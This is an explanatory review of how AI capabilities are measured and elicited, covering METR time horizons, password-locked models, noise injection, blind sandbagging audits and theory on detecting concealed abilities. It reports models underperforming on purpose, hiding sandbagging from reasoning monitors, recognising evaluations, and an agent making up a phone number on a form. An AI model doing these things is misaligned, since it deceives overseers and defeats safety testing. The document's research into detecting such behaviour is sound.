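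Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A system whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. The spline predicted held-out results better than a straight line, mostly because of older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

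Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. They plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time, and the rescaled points almost matched METR's. The trend in ability therefore seems better supported than the estimates in hours.

Repeated runs of the same task add less information than one might expect. If METR's curve were right and runs were independent, a system's runs on a given task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. They did so in 83%. METR therefore needs more long tasks, rather than more attempts at the ones it has, to narrow the interval.

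Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the nearly straight relationship between task length and difficulty continues beyond 30 hours. If difficulty levelled off there, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a modest improvement could raise a system's horizon from 30 hours to several hundred. If difficulty rose more steeply, the horizon could stall while the system kept improving. Results on the existing tasks cannot show which would happen.

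### The human times are censored too

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and, for most tasks, records the geometric mean of the successful times. Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in four hours, and the other two stop after eight hours without a solution. The recorded time is four hours. If the other two would have needed at least eight hours each, the geometric mean for all three would be at least 6.3 hours. Leaving out failed attempts makes such tasks look shorter than they are and the systems that solve them look less capable.

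In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated the size of this effect and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, as we would expect from an error that stretches all the task lengths by a similar factor. An error that varies with difficulty could change the doubling time more. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times for those tasks would be too short relative to the others. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

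Other errors make the horizons too long. For the longest tasks, METR relies mostly on estimates by its researchers or outside experts, and it had timed people successfully on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. With that much noise, many of the tasks at the top of the list are there partly because their recorded lengths are too high, which is another case of the winner's curse.

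METR tried to correct for the noise by adding more of it in simulations, measuring how much the horizon rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by about 25% to 40% with METR's usual logistic curve, but by only 3% to 6% with a single slope for all systems. METR considers these results very uncertain. A simpler check, which treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

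The people METR hires also lack the background knowledge of someone already working on a project. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. These corrections have opposite effects on the estimate, and nobody has yet combined them into one agreed figure.

### Longer and more open-ended tasks

Longer tasks are the most direct remedy. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or more, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The change also altered what METR was measuring. Although the models had not changed, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

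METR concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it had to build much longer tasks. Such tasks are expensive to time because METR typically has about four people attempt each one. For a single 100-hour task, it would have to pay for some 400 hours of skilled work, and some of those people might fail. Estimating the times would be cheaper, but it would bring back the noise that timing people was meant to avoid.

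In November 2026, METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It assesses public models on abilities that could speed up AI research, and concludes that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks, and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

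In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models can saturate one kind of task while clearly failing at another. They are harder to place on a scale of hours because the score depends on people's opinions of the work. Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist who has argued for testing agents on long real-world jobs, welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work was needed.

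In a summary published in November 2026, METR judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on a single task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. Such evidence can support the claim that one model is stronger than another, but one task cannot show the limits of the stronger model's abilities.

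### Judging ability from how a system solves easy tasks

Two AI systems that both get full marks on a test may still differ in how directly they reach the answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether such differences can reveal a system's ability once its scores no longer can. The researchers recreated saturation with older results by taking the tasks that the three best models of one half-year had all solved and collecting transcripts of newer models that had also solved them. They then tried to predict from these transcripts alone how the newer models would do on harder tasks.

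In the best method, a language model compared pairs of transcripts and judged which came from the more capable system. The researchers converted these judgements into an ability score using earlier models whose abilities they knew. Across 16 newer models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that didn't use transcripts. That is a typical error of about 0.5 units on their scale, down from 1.2. The baseline was easy to beat, however, because it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, and new models are usually better.

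The improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Hiding the models' written reasoning made the errors three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science, and companies often withhold the reasoning of their best models. Even with the reasoning hidden, the method beat the baseline for all six closed models tested on coding.

The method failed worst on the reasoning models that arrived in early 2025. It had been calibrated on earlier models, and it underestimated the mathematical ability of the five new reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The average squared error of its estimates was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. A method that infers ability from familiar ways of working can miss the abilities of a system that works in a new way, which is when testers most need a warning. It also needs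 reference models with known abilities, and measuring those abilities requires tasks that some of the models still fail.

### From test tasks to real work

Forecasters use METR's results to predict when AI will be able to do much longer jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as calling them "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Critics doubt that success on self-contained test tasks carries over to ordinary work.

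*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations came from converting scores on a broader capability index into METR's units, so part of the gap may come from that conversion rather than from METR's measurements.

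METR has warned against treating its horizons as a measure of everyday work. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs depend on other people and on unwritten knowledge. In its follow-up research, agents did much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

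The test can also understate what systems do in practice. Cotra points to agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, which are clearly specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than a naive reading of the agents' horizons would suggest.

However, leading the benchmarks does not guarantee good results on real jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of benchmark results.

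## Does probing harder uncover what plain testing misses?

When a system fails a task, a tester can repeat the probe or change it. Active probing means choosing the next probe in response to the results so far, for example by adding a worked example to a prompt that the system misread. The main methods need different kinds of access:

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Better prompts and worked examples | The ability to send messages |
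| Scaffolds and tools | Messages, and software that runs around the model |
| Choosing each task from earlier results | Messages, and many tasks of known difficulty |
| Changing internal activity | Control over the model's calculations as it runs |
| Adding noise | Permission to alter the model's parameters |
| Fine-tuning | Permission to train the model, and something to train it on |

According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, developers commonly either prompt a helpful-only model or fine-tune a model on the dangerous task itself. Prompting is convenient because developers can use one helpful-only model for many tests.

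If probing an ordinary model reveals no hidden ability, the method may be too weak or the model may have none. Researchers therefore test methods on model organisms, which are models trained to hide a known ability. The recovery rate is the share of the hidden performance that a method restores. If a model scores 20% while hiding its ability, 70% when unlocked and 60% after elicitation, the method has restored 40 of the 50 hidden percentage points, a recovery rate of 80%.

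### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most widely used kind of model organism. The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The tasks were programming, mathematics, exam questions and finding mistakes in code. The researchers then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

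Fine-tuning worked best. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice exam needed a few hundred. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. But when the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance often stayed well below the unlocked level, however many there were.

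Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations. This recovered most of the programming ability but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a poor mathematician that it rarely gave correct answers that training could reward.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues built stronger locks using circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen inputs. Prompts could still recover the ability to answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous weapons, especially when they combined worked examples with the start of the model's answer. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the circuit-broken models. A plausible reason is that a multiple-choice answer needs one correct letter, while a program needs hundreds of correct tokens in a row, so a prompt that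 partly removes the lock helps less with programming.

Steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, failed even on the multiple-choice questions. Le and colleagues later recovered nearly everything from their own locked models by changing the models' internal activity in a different way. The failure of one such method is therefore weak evidence that others will fail.

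### Adding noise to the parameters

Fine-tuning requires examples or a way of judging answers. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that needs no training. They add small random numbers to a model's parameters and run the test again. If the model is underperforming on purpose, the noise may disrupt that behavior before it damages the underlying ability, and the score then rises. If the model is not underperforming on purpose, noise should mostly lower its score.

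The researchers tried 100 strengths of noise with five random draws each, and divided the best score with noise by the score without it. This ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for ordinary models and from 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbagging models. The highest ratios partly reflect very low starting scores, since a rise from 5% to 50% gives a ratio of 10, while a rise from 50% to 100% gives only 2. Picking the best of 500 noisy versions also pushes the ratio above 1 by chance, which may explain some of the small gains in ordinary models.

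Most of the sandbagging models in this experiment were prompted to answer incorrectly. Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion parameters, was a more natural case. It was instructed to do its best, but one of the files it had to open was a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. It then solved about two thirds of 30 school problems, and in some wrong answers wrote that it was failing on purpose. Two of the noisy versions solved all 30 and never mentioned the note.

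### A blind test

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) withheld that information from the testers. Staff from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic took part. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and another team had to say which ones. The testers spent 160 working hours without being allowed to train the models, then 80 hours with training allowed.

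| Model | What it did | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid ability on many tasks | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Hid ability at hacking only | Caught | Missed |
| Baobab | Performed honestly | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |
| Maple | Performed honestly | Wrongly accused | Cleared |
| Yew | Performed honestly | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |

After 160 hours, the testers got one verdict in five right and were confident that only Cedar was fit for release. In fact, Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter model imitating an 8-billion-parameter one so closely that its mistakes looked genuine. The testers had relied mainly on prompts. Some of these, such as Bible verses and instructions to do badly, raised some honest models' scores as much as Cedar's, though the testers hadn't expected them to help an honest model.

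Expectations misled the testers as well. Yew was a copy of the small model they used as a trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing. Because it appeared larger, they expected it to do better, so its ordinary mistakes seemed suspicious. Probes that read a model's internal activity for signs of deception pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, which the other team had trained Baobab to overuse.

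Fine-tuning on a single demonstration exposed Cedar, raising its score on each task above the level that its password unlocked. The testers ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks. The researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score on those tasks by about 35 percentage points.

However, honest models improved too. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on graduate-level science by 10 points, and the small reference model gained as much on a reasoning test. A rise after fine-tuning therefore shows that the earlier score underestimated what people can get from the model, but not that the model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples of the tested task to remove any sandbagging, rather than rely on detecting it.

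When a model hides only one ability, the demonstration also has to come from the right task. One science example raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but examples from other tasks barely raised Oak's score on the one ability it hid. This narrows the earlier finding that training on one subject unlocks others, and it means fine-tuning is unlikely to reveal a selectively hidden ability that no tester has thought to train for.

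Adding noise worked poorly in this test. When Taylor and colleagues applied a version of the method after the game, the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it was not. They had seen ratios of around 2 in models that were simply prompted to underperform. The method seems to work much better on models told to underperform than on models trained to imitate a weaker one.

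### When testers have no good examples

For the most advanced or dangerous tasks, testers may have no correct answers to train on. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) examines this case using problems in mathematics, science and competitive programming. The researchers first fine-tuned sandbagging models on flawed examples from a weaker supervisor, which disrupted their underperformance. Reinforcement learning could then bring out answers better than those examples. Neither step was reliable alone. Jang, Falck and colleagues likewise found in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that reinforcement learning alone failed on models built to resist it, while fine-tuning on examples quickly recovered the hidden ability.

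The combined method worked much less well when a model could tell training from deployment. With a very weak supervisor, the recovery rate fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. In some runs, reinforcement learning partly undid the gains from fine-tuning because the model learned to answer correctly only during training.

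### What planted abilities can show

A method that fails to find an ability researchers know is there can also fail elsewhere. Success is harder to generalise, because it may depend on how the researchers hid the ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password is a simple rule, whereas a natural ability might stay hidden for more complicated reasons. They had also trained their models to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability unusually easy to uncover. In a small-scale test, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Some locks were also fragile. Training a locked model on the weak model's own answers slightly raised its scores on two of the four tasks, although those answers contained nothing worth learning. A method that appears to find a hidden ability may therefore only have disturbed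 the lock.

The small number of models tested is another limit. One demonstration recovered the hidden performance of both sandbagging models in its final blind test. Even if these were a random sample of such models, two successes would establish with 95% confidence only that the method works on at least 22% of them.

Model organisms are also a biased sample of hidden abilities. To show that an ability is present, researchers need a password or some other way to bring it out. They can't build a model organism for an ability that nobody knows how to elicit, and those abilities worry testers most.

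### Choosing tasks near the edge of ability

A tester who can only send messages can still choose tasks more carefully. Most tasks in a fixed benchmark are so easy or so hard for a given system that the result is almost certain in advance. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose a method called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which looks for tasks that the system passes about half the time. It uses the Rasch model, a simple form of item-response theory:

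chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)),

where θ is the system's ability and β is the task's difficulty. Each attempt at a task with pass rate p adds p(1 − p) units of information about θ, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total. A hundred attempts at tasks with a 50% pass rate give a standard error of 0.2. If the pass rate is 99%, they give a standard error of 1.0, and matching the 0.2 would take about 2,500 attempts.

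Wang and colleagues applied the method to refusing harmful requests, accepting harmless ones, following detailed instructions and standing by a correct answer under pressure. Nine reference models made 40 attempts at every task in each category, and their results fixed the tasks' difficulties. A new system then gets the task that should be most informative given its results so far. If it is stronger or weaker than the reference models, a search program builds new tasks for it by adding complications, such as a role-play or a length limit, to simple requests. There are about 10 million possible combinations of three complications for the harmful requests, so the program more often uses requests and complications that have produced pass rates near 50%. The reference models then attempt the new tasks to place them on the same scale.

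Wang and colleagues cite an earlier adaptive method that needed only a fiftieth as many questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. But that method relied on results from 102 models to set the questions' difficulty levels.

The scale is least reliable for systems stronger than all the reference models. Suppose a new system passes a task half the time and each reference model fails it 40 times out of 40. Each reference model's pass rate could be anywhere from zero to 7%, with 95% confidence, so those attempts set no upper limit on the task's difficulty. A task chosen because a few attempts came out near 50% also needs fresh attempts, for the same reason as the best of 50 prompts.

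A more basic problem for hidden abilities is that adaptive choice finds the limit of what a system does only under the current way of asking. Without its password, Cedar would soon score at the level of the small model it imitates, and the test would stop including much harder tasks. The estimate would be precise but far below Cedar's real ability. The same could happen to an honest system that fails ordinary tasks but can do one unusual hard task. Testers can guard against this by adding some hard tasks at random and repeating the test with several ways of asking.

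### Reporting an inner and an outer limit

*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) proposes reporting two limits on a system's capability and the gap between them. The inner limit covers everything that testers have got the system to do within a stated budget, including random mixtures of those behaviours. The outer limit covers every behaviour that the probes have not ruled out. The true capability lies between the two limits, and testers can stop when the gap is small.

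Suppose the best prompt for a single task succeeds 30% of the time, and the best possible elicitation would do at most five percentage points better. Ignoring sampling error, the inner limit is then 30% and the outer limit is 35%.

Liu's theorem assumes the size of this shortfall and provides no way to find it. A wrong assumption would produce a false outer limit, as with GPT-4 Turbo and the buffer overflows. The proposal usefully makes the assumption explicit, but testers still have to justify it.

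The outer limit depends less on assumptions about untested tasks. Liu's main result covers untested tasks only when they are new ways of scoring behaviour in a fixed list of situations. For situations outside the list, Liu assumes the worst. If they make up 20% of a system's work, they can widen the gap by up to 20 points, just as missing outcomes widen Manski's worst-case bounds. This requires no guess about how the system performs in those situations, but it does require knowing their share of the work.

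If a system's work never repeats a situation exactly, each tested situation makes up a negligible share of that work. Liu proves that any finite number of probes then leaves as much worst-case uncertainty about the system's behaviour as no probes. Random samples can still estimate the system's average success rate, because Liu's result concerns how it behaves in each situation.

Guaranteeing a small gap could also take an enormous number of probes. To keep the gap in success rate to at most about seven percentage points, Liu's formula gives a sufficient number of about 26,000 probes for two situations with two possible actions each, and about 3.5 × 10²⁵ for ten such situations. Fewer may be enough, but there is also a lower bound on the number needed, which for ten situations rises about 23-fold each time the permitted error is halved.

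### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

Fine-tuning recovered the most ability in the experiments where abilities were planted, but it might also have taught the model something new. Oak's password raised its hacking score by 13 points, while training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. The difference of about 22 points could come from an ability the password did not unlock, or from something the model learned from the demonstration.

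Good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, as *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes.

Researchers have therefore looked at how much a model has to learn before it improves. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure this in bits. The loss on an example is the number of bits of surprise at the correct answer, or −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it. Their measure is

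excess description length = (sum of the losses on n training examples, each taken just before the model trains on it) − n × (average loss on new examples after training).

Suppose two models start by giving each option of a two-option question a 50% chance, a loss of 1 bit, and both reach a loss of 0.1 bits after 100 examples. The first model drops to 0.1 bits right after the first example, so its losses add up to 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 bits, and its excess description length is 10.9 − 100 × 0.1 = 0.9 bits. The second improves evenly over the 100 examples, so its losses add up to about 55 bits, and its excess description length is about 45 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the first probably needed only a hint about what to do.

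*Bits That Count* (2026) applied the measure to several families of language models. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes a few bits from one example were enough. In controlled experiments, this pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

Counting bits also gives a fairer comparison than counting examples. Greenblatt and colleagues needed one demonstration for programming and a few hundred for the multiple-choice exam. But a four-option answer carries two bits for a model that finds all the options equally likely, while a program of several hundred tokens can carry hundreds. The two tasks may therefore have needed similar amounts of information.

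Limiting how much of the model can change gives similar evidence. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold about as much information as 200 characters of plain text, which seems too little to contain a complex new skill. Recovering 95% of the improvement took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. Since 10,000 parameters can hold about 20,000 characters, that result is weaker evidence that the model already had the ability.

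A small amount of information can still teach a model something important. In the blind test, one demonstration raised most models to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses. The opponent always replied in the same way, so a model could succeed by copying the demonstrated moves. Specifying those moves, chosen from nine squares, then seven, five and three, takes only about ten bits of information. A model that fails at a dangerous task might likewise lack only one fact of similar size.

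Control models can help show whether training uncovered a hidden ability or taught a new one. Testers give the same training to a model known to lack the ability, and if it improves as much, the training probably taught the task. The honest models' gains at noughts and crosses were a sign of this. But for a new and unusually strong model, testers have no control that differs only in lacking the ability. An older model differs in many other ways and may learn more slowly, so a smaller gain would not prove that the new model already had the ability.

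Whether the distinction matters depends on who could use the system. If an attacker can fine-tune it in the same way, they can obtain the ability in either case. If the company keeps the parameters private and allows no fine-tuning, an existing ability is the greater concern because somebody might find a prompt that brings it out.

### Gaps measured in ordinary models

For ordinary models, testers can only compare one way of asking with a better one. The difference in scores is a lower bound on the elicitation gap, such as 66 points for GPT-4 Turbo or 36 points for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

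Gringras and Salahshoor used published results on software repair to illustrate how such losses might combine. By their estimates, a system retains about 53% of its measured performance with a weaker scaffold, 69% with weaker tools and 90% without reasoning. Multiplying these figures gives about a third of the measured performance. However, each comparison also involves a different model, usually an older or weaker one, so the figures probably overstate the effect of the settings. The losses may not multiply either, since extra reasoning can make up for a poor scaffold. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite METR's work on certain agent tasks, where changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

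Open-world tests with human help are designed to measure best-case performance directly. An agent may fail a benchmark task because a website requires proof that it is human, or because a service limits its requests. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people should remove such obstacles when they are unrelated to the ability being tested. This is feasible for one or two tasks, but not for hundreds. In their App Store test, a person stepped in at a point where an automatic benchmark would probably have recorded a failure.

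These tests can also have much larger budgets. The App Store run cost about $1,000. Development cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. An earlier project in which Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000. At such prices testers rarely repeat a run, and Kapoor and colleagues advise against using the results to rank agents.

Reading the records closely can also change how a success should be interpreted. The agent in the App Store test made up a phone number for Apple's review form. The app still went on sale, but a company that asked an agent to publish its app would probably not consider the job properly done.

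## Can testing show that an ability is absent?

Training on the task, added noise and better prompts can bring out abilities that plain testing misses. If none of them raises the score, the system may lack the ability or may be hiding it too well for these methods to reveal. The second possibility is hard to rule out because a system that hides an ability controls what the tester sees.

Suppose two systems take the same 200 chemistry questions. The first can answer only 60. The second could answer 180, including those 60, but it copies the first system's wrong answers to the other 140. Both score 30%. A tester who began by thinking there was a 10% chance of facing the second system should still think so afterwards, because both systems were certain to produce this result. Another million questions wouldn't change that estimate as long as the second system kept giving the same answers as the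 first.

This is informative censoring in its most extreme form. The second system's true results on 120 questions are missing because it would have answered them correctly. When a run hits a cap or ends in a refusal, the log records it, so testers know which outcomes are missing, but a deliberate wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer. To get worst-case bounds, testers must therefore treat all 140 failures as possible successes, which gives a range from 30% to 100%. As with the competing causes of death that Tsiatis studied, more data of the same kind can't show which explanation is right.

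Less careful concealment can leave traces. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains how forensic neuropsychologists use multiple-choice tests to look for feigned impairment. On 50 questions with two options each, a person who guesses gets 15 or fewer right only about three times in 1,000, so a score that low suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them. When the study's researchers tried this idea on small language models told to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) examines this tendency as a possible warning sign, but notes that a sophisticated system could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of an honest one.

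Another approach is to compare a model with itself. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers gave models a reason to do badly on dangerous-capability tests, then asked the same questions with and without a note saying they were part of such a test. They counted only questions the model answered correctly without the note, so they knew it could answer them. A lower score with the note shows that the model is prepared to sandbag, though not that it did so on any real test. The comparison also misses abilities that the model hides both with and without the note.

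### What an evaluator can tell apart

Mahran treats the problem as one about the evaluator's eyesight. He describes every agent, whether an AI system or the person or program that evaluates it, by the inputs it cannot tell apart:

s ≡ s′ for an agent if it perceives the inputs s and s′ as the same.

An agent's partition sorts all possible inputs into groups that the agent cannot tell apart. A system is at least as sharp as its evaluator if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the evaluator can. The proofs assume that an input affects an agent's reply only through what the agent perceives, so the agent must reply identically to any two inputs in the same group.

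In Mahran's worked example, the inputs are twenty solutions to a problem. Each ends in a digit from 0 to 9, and each digit has one solution with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning. The evaluator reads only the final digit. In an "echo test", it sends the system a solution and accepts any reply it cannot tell apart from that solution, which here means any solution with the same final digit.

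A system that reads both the reasoning and the digit can always reply with the valid solution for that digit, and so pass all twenty times. A system that reads only the digit can send the same twenty replies, so the evaluator can't tell the two apart. A system that mistakes 8 for 3 must give the same reply to the valid solutions ending in 3 and in 8, so it must fail on at least one of them.

Mahran proves that both outcomes hold generally. If every input has an acceptable reply, a system at least as sharp as its evaluator can pass any test the evaluator can grade. It can also behave exactly like a system no sharper than the evaluator. A system that misses a distinction the evaluator makes will fail the echo test, provided the evaluator tries both inputs that the system confuses. A system can ignore a difference it perceives but can't respond to one it doesn't, so a pass establishes a minimum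 for its sharpness but no maximum.

A tester who took failure on the echo test as a sign of concealment would wrongly suspect a system that honestly mistakes 8 for 3 and miss one that secretly reads the reasoning. Adding a second judge who reads the reasoning lets a cooperative system prove that it reads the reasoning too. But a concealing system can keep sending only valid solutions and fail on the ten flawed ones, just as a system that reads only the digit would.

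The result on sandbagging follows from the same argument. If a system is at least as sharp as a weaker model, it can reply exactly as that model would. An evaluator who sees only behaviour then can't tell the two apart, however sharp the evaluator is and however many follow-up questions it asks. Asking the system what it can do doesn't help, because although a tester can refute a false claim of ability by setting the task, a system that falsely denies an ability can support the denial by failing. Mahran concludes that anyone who infers inability from behaviour alone in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) must assume that the system is cooperating.

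### Does the theory fit real systems?

The claim about exact imitation is hard to dispute, since it means little more than that identical behaviour looks identical. The claim that testing exposes a less capable system depends on much stronger assumptions.

One of the theorem's assumptions is that the evaluator tries every input. If there are a million inputs and the system confuses just two of them with each other, a random sample of 1,000 has about a one-in-a-million chance of including both. Real tests cover only some of the inputs, so they give a weaker lower bound than the theorem does. They also make it easier for a system to imitate a weaker model, because it has to match that model only on the tested inputs.

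Random replies matter less. A system that can't tell two inputs apart might pass on both by luck, but Mahran shows that the chance of this is at most 1/4. If the evaluator tries each input m times, the chance of passing every time is at most 1/4^m, which is below 0.1% when m is 5.

The theory also excludes systems that carry information from one probe to the next. It covers an ordinary chatbot if each whole conversation counts as one input, but not an agent that saves notes between tasks. The notes might help the agent keep up a consistent imitation, or they might contain evidence that testers could find.

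A bigger difficulty is that language models can repeat their input word for word. A system that can do this responds differently to every input, so by Mahran's definition it is as sharp as any evaluator, regardless of what it understands. Its wrong answers are then failures of skill, which the theory does not cover. Mahran acknowledges this. The theory's reassuring result, that testing exposes less sharp systems, is therefore of little use for language models, while its warning about imitation still applies.

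Finally, Mahran proves that a suitable way of replying exists, but not that a real system could find it. An exact imitator has to reproduce the weaker model's mistakes. Cedar, which passed as a much smaller model in the blind test, did not have to work out these mistakes because the researchers had trained it to imitate a real model. Taylor and colleagues point out that this training also left no written scheming for a monitor to catch. A system that decided to sandbag on its own might have to plan its mistakes, and that planning could reveal the sandbagging. But testers can treat imperfect imitation as proof of concealment only if they know what mistakes an honest weak system would make.

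### Can current models underperform on purpose?

Current models can underperform when told to, and at least one can largely hide it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes an experiment in which OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A tester who saw only the lower score would have little reason to suspect that the models were underperforming.

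OpenAI then had another model read the written reasoning behind the spoiled answers and look for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI told the two models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's, and none of Astra's on a set of programming tasks. For comparison, Mahran cites a 2025 experiment by Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel, in which a monitor missed 16% to 36% of successful sandbagging by models that had information about the monitor. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

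These experiments show what models can do when instructed, but there is less evidence about what they do unasked. In a test that did not prompt Astra to sabotage AI safety research, AISI found no cases of it doing so. Mahran mentions a 2024 study in which two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, appear to have sandbagged to pursue a goal they had acquired in training.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model recognises the test. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo had only three days for testing and did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, according to OpenAI. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests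 from real use, although this had affected its behaviour only modestly so far.

A developer can also choose to make a model underperform. An early version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 described limits, invisible to users, on the model's help with frontier AI development. In the discussion *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one participant doubted that an outsider who had never seen the model's full performance could easily tell that it had been reduced. An outside tester faces the same difficulty whether the developer or the model causes the underperformance.

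### What would support an upper bound?

To set an upper bound, testers need a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the person or system they are worried about. For misuse by people, such a stand-in is fairly easy to find. If 100 skilled professionals with the latest published methods can't get a model to help with an attack, a lone amateur probably can't either. New methods may appear, so testers have to repeat the test over time.

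Finding a stand-in is harder when a system might perform better in real use than in tests. Developers often use a helpful-only version, but they must then argue that its training removed every likely cause of underperformance. This argument is plausible for a general reluctance to cause harm, which would show up on many training tasks. It is less plausible for a system that holds back only on the few tests that matter most, so developers need separate evidence that such selective sandbagging is unlikely.

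Evidence that a model isn't sandbagging might include its inability to devise a sandbagging strategy, scores that fit the trend of earlier models, or better results on easy tasks than on hard ones, as an honest model would show. Sandbagging on a few tasks can make those scores look odd, and sandbagging on many gives ordinary training more chances to remove it. But the trend is useful evidence only for abilities that grow predictably, and the results for Astra make it harder to argue that models can't sandbag convincingly.

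Four kinds of argument could support an upper bound. Each replaces the assumption of cooperation with something else that testers must justify.

| Route | Argument | What testers must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training on the task would have exposed the ability | The system cannot resist the training |
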